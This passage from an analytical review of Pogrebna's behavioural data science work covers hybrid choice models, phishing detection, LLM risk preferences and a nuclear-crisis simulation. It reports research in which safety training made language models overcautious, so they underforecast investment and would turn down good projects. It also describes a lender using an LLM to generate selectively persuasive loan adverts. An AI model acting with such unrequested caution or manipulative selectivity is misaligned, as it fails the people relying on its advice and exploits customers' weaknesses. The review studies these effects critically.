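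When the gambles included numbers, BEAST-GB was still more accurate than a fine-tuned GPT-4o, with a typical error of 9.7 points against 10.2. The lead is small and comes from 104 test problems, and GPT-4o is now two years old.

### Centaur and Chiron

Some researchers have gone further and trained language models on many kinds of human behaviour. The best-known of these models is Centaur, which learned from more than ten million decisions in psychological experiments, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* (2025). In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than existing cognitive models did, and that it coped with tasks unlike those in its training data. Its developers did not have to choose a theory for each task. These results weaken the claim that AI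 mispredicts people because it lacks decision theory, although they do not show that Centaur would beat a good hybrid model.

In November 2026, Ye, Huo and colleagues introduced a model called Chiron in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. Its training and evaluation data include 1.4 million answers and choices, many of them from personality questionnaires. Chiron learns to estimate 109 psychological characteristics, such as anxiety or conscientiousness, from what a person has written or answered. It uses the same internal representation to predict what that person will answer next. Across 29 areas of behaviour, its average accuracy was 50.4%, against 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models.

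Chiron is arguably closer to Pogrebna's idea than Centaur is, because its developers built psychological measurement into the training. However, they drew on personality psychology rather than decision theory. The comparison with general-purpose models also can't separate the value of the psychology from the value of the data, since those models had no special training on these questionnaires.

Training on behavioural data does not guarantee accuracy either. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and related tasks. Models specially trained on behavioural data often did worse than general-purpose ones at predicting individuals, but they were better at reproducing the variety of human responses, which general-purpose models tend to understate. A retailer forecasting total demand and a doctor advising one patient might therefore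 want different models.

### How much data, and from whom

Pogrebna's claim about smaller training sets has fairly good support. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) used a laboratory dataset of choices on 150 problems. A neural network trained only on these choices overfitted, meaning that it learned the quirks of its examples and failed on new data. Pretraining it on BEAST's predictions for artificial gambles reduced the overfitting. With a much larger online dataset of over 13,000 problems, the same pretraining cut one network's typical error from 11.4 to 10.0 points but did not improve another network.

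The study's main purpose was to test whether models trained on one group of people could predict the behaviour of another. Their predictions were poor. The table gives typical errors, in percentage points, on test problems from each dataset.

| Model | Laboratory choices | Online choices |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Neural network, trained on BEAST's predictions and laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
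| Same network with added decision noise | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Neural network, trained on online choices | 13.9 | 11.4 |

Thomas and colleagues call this dataset bias. The online participants' choices were closer to 50:50, even when one gamble was plainly better. The researchers suspected that some participants were guessing and the rest chose more erratically than people in a laboratory. Adding both kinds of noise to the laboratory network accounted for more than half of the discrepancy.

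A developer with data on 13,000 choice problems could therefore mistake participants' inattention for a human preference. Theory alone doesn't prevent this, as BEAST's error also rose by 6 points when it was applied to online data. Plonsky and colleagues found that BEAST-GB generalised well to experimental settings it had not seen, so a hybrid of theory and machine learning may do better. But the customers of a shop or a bank differ from experimental participants in more ways than two groups of participants differ from each other.

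### Whether the explanation is true

A hybrid model is easier to trace than a large neural network. In the invented example, a developer can see that the theory gave 79% and the algorithm subtracted 12 points. This is harder with BEAST-GB because its algorithm combines 38 inputs. But Plonsky and colleagues point out that its predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. They argue that BEAST's main assumptions, that people care about average payoffs and the chance of regret, can therefore usually explain BEAST-GB's predictions.

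That explains the model's output, but the person may have chosen for another reason. Suppose two people both take a sure 40 over a coin flip for 100 or nothing. Anna values money by its square root, while Ben always expects the worst outcome. A model of either kind predicts both choices correctly. If the losing side of the coin pays 10 instead of nothing, the flip is worth 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √10 = 6.58 to Anna, which is more than √40 = 6.32, so she switches to the gamble. Ben compares 10 with 40 and still takes the 40. A financial adviser with the wrong explanation for Ben's choice would not have noticed until the options changed.

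A well-chosen new problem can separate such explanations, which more data of the same kind can't do. Researchers can also loosen a theory's assumptions and see which ones survive. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) did this for theories of how people learn from rewards, which usually assume that a person keeps a running estimate of each option's value and adjusts it a little after each reward. The researchers replaced parts of the theory with neural networks and found that successful models needed separate, more flexible memories of the past. The popular theories were easy to interpret but apparently wrong about how people learn. This kind of hybrid may explain more than one that only corrects a theory's predictions, because it can reveal which part of the theory is wrong.

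### Prediction and manipulation

A company that can better predict people's choices can also better steer them. CommBank, an Australian bank that lists Pogrebna among its behavioural science experts, says that behavioural data science can help it identify customers with present bias, a tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The bank says it aims to improve customers' financial wellbeing. It could use this information to offer customers with present bias automatic savings plans, but a less scrupulous lender could use it to sell them expensive credit.

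The study of lotteries described in words shows how easy it could become to steer people's choices. Marantz and Plonsky had a language model write some of the descriptions to make people more or less likely to choose a gamble. They forbade it to lie but let it leave out the disadvantages. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then predicted how people would choose between descriptions. A seller could combine the two steps by generating fifty truthful descriptions of a loan, predicting the response to each and showing every customer the most effective one. Marantz and Plonsky did not test such a system, but it would need only the techniques they used.

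Pogrebna raises the general problem in Habit Weekly, where she asks how far risks to people's values should constrain AI systems' pursuit of profit, and how such systems shape attitudes and beliefs. She answers that the field should "embed human values into the heart and operation of AI systems" and find ways to verify their accountability. This is an aim and would not stop the lender. The 2019 scheme with Yeung and Howes is more concrete, because a regulator could demand to see what the system predicts and how the lender uses it. The handbook also has a chapter on data trusts, in which trustees control how others may use people's data.

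Existing law covers only part of the problem. The EU AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, but a truthful, selective loan advert might not meet that threshold. If an explainable model shows that a customer borrows because she gives little weight to next year's repayments, the lender could use this to advertise the cash and play down the repayments. But a regulator with access to the same model could see which weakness the lender was exploiting.

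## Cyber security, the behaviour of algorithms and nuclear crises, 2021 to 2026

Online criminals, like lenders, exploit people's weaknesses. Pogrebna has worked on this problem by comparing countries' cyber security policies and helping to build an email filter. More recently, she has studied nuclear crises, in which leaders may take advice from AI systems that have their own biases.

### National values and cyber security

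Some governments do far more than others to regulate cyber security. In *Using human values-based approach to understand cross-cultural commitment toward regulation and governance*, Kharlamov and Pogrebna (2019) proposed that national values explain part of the difference. The article appeared online in 2019 and in a journal issue in 2021.

In their theory, people in countries that prize individual autonomy take more risks online, so their governments regulate more to limit the damage. In countries where people see themselves mainly as members of a group, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz calls embeddedness, custom restrains them, so their governments can regulate less.

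The data on values came from Schwartz's surveys of over 75,000 people in 74 countries, many of them schoolteachers and students. Respondents rated how important values such as obedience, pleasure and creativity were in their lives. Kharlamov and Pogrebna compared each country's averages with its score on the 2017 Global Cybersecurity Index. The UN's telecommunications agency calculates this index from 25 indicators of a country's laws, technical institutions, strategy, training and cooperation with others.

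As predicted, countries with high embeddedness had lower scores (a correlation of −0.41). Scores were higher in countries that value pleasure and excitement (0.45) and in those that value freedom and curiosity (0.35). The strongest of these correlations accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between countries.

The theory depends on people's risk-taking online, which Kharlamov and Pogrebna did not measure in the 74 countries. They cite surveys in which Chinese people took more cyber risks than Americans, and Americans more than the British, but three countries are too few to establish a worldwide pattern. A simpler explanation is that effective governments do more of everything, including cyber security. The study's figures fit this well, since embeddedness had a correlation of −0.73 with government effectiveness, much stronger than its correlation with the cyber security index.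 Kharlamov and Pogrebna took account of national income, in four bands, but not of the quality of government.

### RAIDER

In spear phishing, an attacker poses as somebody the victim trusts, such as a manager who urgently needs a payment. *RAIDER* (Evans, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2021) describes a program to detect spear phishing emails. Pogrebna was the sixth of the paper's eight authors.

RAIDER examines only an email's header, the technical record that contains traces of the sender's software and the email's route. It learns what each sender's headers usually look like. When a new email arrives, it finds the earlier emails with the most similar headers and uses them to predict who sent it. If the predicted sender doesn't match the address on the email, RAIDER flags the email as an attack.

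A header contains many details, and most are useless for this purpose. RAIDER chooses among them by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. It adds a detail, measures the change in accuracy and keeps a running average for that detail. If a detail raises accuracy by 4 percentage points in one trial and lowers it by 1 in the next, its average is +1.5 and RAIDER keeps it. RAIDER drops details with a zero or negative average. The process takes about 25 minutes, and Evans and colleagues reported that RAIDER needed 55% fewer inputs than an existing system with hand-picked inputs.

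The researchers could not find enough real spear-phishing emails for a test, so they created 1,201 fake ones and mixed them with 1,201 genuine emails. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the attacker has | RAIDER's accuracy | Accuracy with hand-picked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sender's address | 94% | 90% |
| Emails from others at the sender's organisation | 83% | 83% |
| Emails from the sender | 62% | 62% |

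The abstract reports a rise from 49% to 62% on the hardest attacks, but that compares RAIDER with a version of itself prepared for a different attack. RAIDER only matched the older system. One of the other figures must also be wrong, because Evans and colleagues report that detection using the hand-picked inputs caught fewer than 20% of the hardest attacks, and a detector that misses four fifths of the attacks can score at most 60% on a test like this one.

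Even with 94% accuracy, RAIDER would be difficult to use. If one email in 1,000 were an attack and RAIDER misjudged 6% of genuine emails, it would raise about 60 false alarms for every real attack.

RAIDER models the traces that a sender's habits leave in an email header, but it does not model the victim. Evans and colleagues describe spear phishing as partly psychological manipulation, but their program does not analyse the message text, so it can't detect appeals to urgency or authority. Excluding the text protects privacy but omits the part of the problem that behavioural scientists know most about. Neither cyber security study tests Pogrebna's main claim, that decision theory improves software.

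### How language models choose

Algorithmic behaviour, the second of Pogrebna's three strands, depends on the claim that algorithms have regularities and biases of their own. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, attribute these biases to the training data, the design of the model, the goal it optimises and the way people interact with it. The claim is interesting only if the behaviour is stable enough to predict and the developers did not plan it. Other researchers have tested large language models for such behaviour, often with the same kinds of gambles that Pogrebna studied in people.

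Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave three pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people. They varied which option came first, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choice. In some versions, they replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes. They compared the choices with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher average payoff, and so would prefer a coin flip for 100 to a sure 40.

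The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, chose much as the imaginary chooser would. The leading ones, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had correlations with it of 0.86 to 1. The leading conversational models, which lack this training, had correlations below 0.5. They often changed their choice when the options swapped places or when gains became losses, considerably more than people did. Ge and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to training in mathematical reasoning, because models with a common origin fell into different groups depending on whether they had received it.

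Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The choice of gambles probably exaggerates the gap, since Ge and colleagues picked pairs in which people tend not to choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. The study also used only three pairs, and the models are now about a year old.

Ge and colleagues use "rational" too narrowly when they apply it to the imaginary chooser. A person with square-root utility takes the sure 40, which is consistent with expected utility theory. The order effects are better evidence of bias, because no standard theory makes the choice between two gambles depend on the order in which they appear.

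The study also supports Blavatskyy and Pogrebna's earlier warning about noise. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the human choices. One version had a single parameter for how consistently people choose and another for loss aversion. It gave a utility exponent of 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion. The other let people choose more erratically between losses than between gains, and it gave an exponent of 0.87, which is close to indifference to risk. Both versions fitted about equally well. Anyone testing whether a bank's chatbot is too cautious will face the same difficulty.

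### Training and caution

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 language models with five tasks, each repeated 100 times. In one task, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it. It has a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. The average gain is 15.5 cents per dollar bet, so a model that only wanted to maximise its average gain would bet all $10. Some models bet everything, and others bet nothing.

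These differences were fairly stable. When Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the stakes by 10 or 100, the models' original ranking explained 45% to 95% of the variation in the new one, depending on the task. Models that described themselves as risk averse also tended to choose more cautiously.

The team then tested whether safety training affects caution by training five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The clearest results came from Mistral-7B, a small model that began with few restrictions.

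| Mistral-7B's average response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet out of $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
| Bet out of $100 | $58.75 | $0 |
| Choice from six gambles (1 is safest) | 4.05 | 2 |
| Investment in shares rather than bonds (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a 10% improvement in ethics scores reduced risk-taking by 2% to 8%, although nobody had trained the models to invest cautiously. The examples of helpfulness and honesty did not contain the word "risk", yet training on either kind made Mistral describe itself as risk averse every time.

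Ouyang and colleagues conclude that instructions can't easily undo the effect. When they told the fully trained Mistral to be risk-loving, it still bet nothing. But a version trained only in harmlessness bet $9.00 out of $10 on the same instruction, more than the original model's $8.16, so instructions can sometimes override the caution. The training may also have changed more than Mistral's attitude to risk, since its score on a sentiment test fell from 70% to 17%. Among the wider set of models, safety rankings explained only about 9% of the variation in risk rankings. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can make a model cautious, but weaker evidence that such training explains why today's models differ in their risk-taking.

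The side effect could be expensive. When the team asked models to forecast companies' investment from transcripts of calls with investors, light training sometimes improved the forecasts, but heavy training made them too low. A bank that switched to a "safer" model might therefore turn down good projects without anyone deciding it should.

Pogrebna's claim holds up well for language models, although the biases are specific to certain models and kinds of training rather than common to all algorithms. They also often differ from human biases, so a psychologist can't assume that a chatbot makes the same mistakes as a person.

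### A simulated nuclear crisis

An adviser whose recommendation changes with the order in which the options are presented would be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. The European Leadership Network (ELN), a group of past, present and future European leaders concerned with security, has worked with Pogrebna on how new technologies might affect such a crisis. The ELN and the AI and Cyber Futures Institute, which she then directed, built a prototype digital twin, a computer model of a real system for testing decisions in advance. The German foreign ministry funded the project.

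Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Technological complexity and risk reduction*, argue that ordinary risk statistics work badly for nuclear crises because they are rare and scholars disagree about which events count as one. A simulation can produce more cases to study. It could also replay real incidents, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, changing one factor at a time. (Pogrebna and colleagues attribute that alarm to radar, but satellites caused it.) But nobody can check a simulated result, such as a finding that better intelligence would have calmed the Cuban Missile Crisis, because the real crisis happened only once.

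Experts tested the prototype between October 2024 and February 2025. It simulates parts of high-level decision-making and covers three technologies: cyber attacks, AI and deepfakes. Pogrebna and colleagues propose a much larger system with five parts:

- a model of the crisis that draws on current intelligence and past cases
- tests of whether command and communication systems can withstand cyber attacks and false information
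- analysis of how biases and outside pressure affect leaders' decisions
- scenarios in which officials can practise and revise their policies
- safeguards against misuse

They describe a digital twin as a model that receives live data and continuously updates itself. In the workshop Pogrebna and Paul reported in 2026, the prototype ran a fixed crisis scenario, so it was closer to a computerised war game than to a digital twin.

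Participants in that workshop, who included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, played the scenario three times. In the first round they had diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions. The second added deepfakes, cyber disruption and AI-written misinformation. The third kept these and added warnings, but no recommendations, at points where bias might affect a decision.

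Pogrebna and Paul list seven biases that the participants thought important. Several concern the enemy, such as assuming that every peace offer is a trick, or that one's own missiles are defensive and the enemy's are not. Others are overconfidence, the illusion of control, deference to senior people, filling gaps in the evidence with existing beliefs, and planning for the worst case.

A simple calculation shows the danger of the last of these, which is easy to defend when the worst case is annihilation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning system never misses an attack, gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million. Only about one alarm in 100 is then real, so a leader who retaliated "just in case" would almost always be starting the war herself. Decision theorists could add such calculations to the prototype's warnings.

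The participants also expected decision-makers to trust AI selectively, accepting its output when it matched their views and setting it aside when it didn't. One said of the simulated system, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". Such selective trust is plausible, and it would make an AI adviser least useful when a leader is wrong.

However, the workshop provided little validation. Every group played the rounds in the same order and had already seen the crisis twice when the warnings appeared, so practice could explain any better decisions in the third round. Giving the warnings to only half the groups, chosen at random, would address this. The organisers also asked participants to look for bias, and many already knew the research on it, so it is unsurprising that their list matches the textbooks. Pogrebna and Paul's summary of the findings consists of participants' observations and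 doesn't give figures for how often each round ended in escalation. They did not set out to measure the accuracy of a particular AI model.

The 2025 brief nevertheless makes four recommendations to governments. Pogrebna and colleagues want the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states, to set up a working group on the safeguards to build into digital twins. They ask the five recognised nuclear powers to discuss how new technologies affect nuclear risk and how to use twins responsibly. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would form another working group, open to states with and without nuclear weapons. Finally, each nuclear power would study whether to adopt the proposed system.

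Talks and feasibility studies are reasonable requests for an early prototype, but adoption would need much stronger evidence, partly because a flawed twin could do harm. Pogrebna and colleagues warn that a state could simulate its enemy under biased assumptions and use the result to justify striking first. They suggest strict verification and multilateral oversight, but a nuclear power is unlikely to let rivals inspect a model built from its secrets.

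The experiments on language models suggest an easier next step. Researchers could give an AI adviser the same intelligence with the options in a different order, and see whether its advice changes and whether people notice. That would measure a machine bias directly, without requiring a model of the whole command system.

### The Cambridge handbook

*The Cambridge Handbook of Behavioural Data Science*, which Pogrebna and Hills edited, took much longer than planned. ELN still called it "forthcoming" in February 2026.

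The publisher describes a book of 650 pages in four parts. The first three follow Pogrebna's three strands, and the fourth covers applications. Chapter 10 deals with human aspects of AI-related risks and chapter 16 with machine behaviour. Other subjects include models of thinking, social networks, explainable AI and the ethics of large language models. A book from 2021, before ChatGPT, would have had much less on the ethics of large language models, so the delay probably made the part on algorithms more useful.

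### Pogrebna on the risks of AI

Pogrebna's work for ELN mainly concerns people who trust AI when they shouldn't. She and her co-authors warn in the 2025 brief that officials could mistake an AI system's assessment of a threat for fact, especially if they have only minutes to decide and can't see how it reached its conclusion. The system might misclassify a routine military exercise as an attack, or an enemy might feed it false data to cause such an error. Pogrebna and her colleagues therefore call for "extreme caution", with humans in charge and realistic tests before anyone uses the system.

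She and Paul take a more mixed view of AI's effect on judgement. They write that in the workshop it sometimes reinforced overconfidence and sometimes exposed hidden assumptions or led people to consider alternatives. They want designers to make bias visible so that a group has a reason to stop and question its first interpretation.

In the 2025 brief, Pogrebna and her co-authors do not discuss AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or whether an AI system might escape human control. They insist on human oversight because AI can be wrong, opaque or open to manipulation, and these reasons do not depend on any particular view about loss of control.

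Her ELN profile, *Ganna Pogrebna*, also lists a podcast episode on AI and existential risk, *Ok, Doomer! The NEVER podcast* by Saltini and Seifert (2024). The profile's summary of the episode mentions nuclear weapons, arms control and global regulation, but does not attribute any opinion on them to her.
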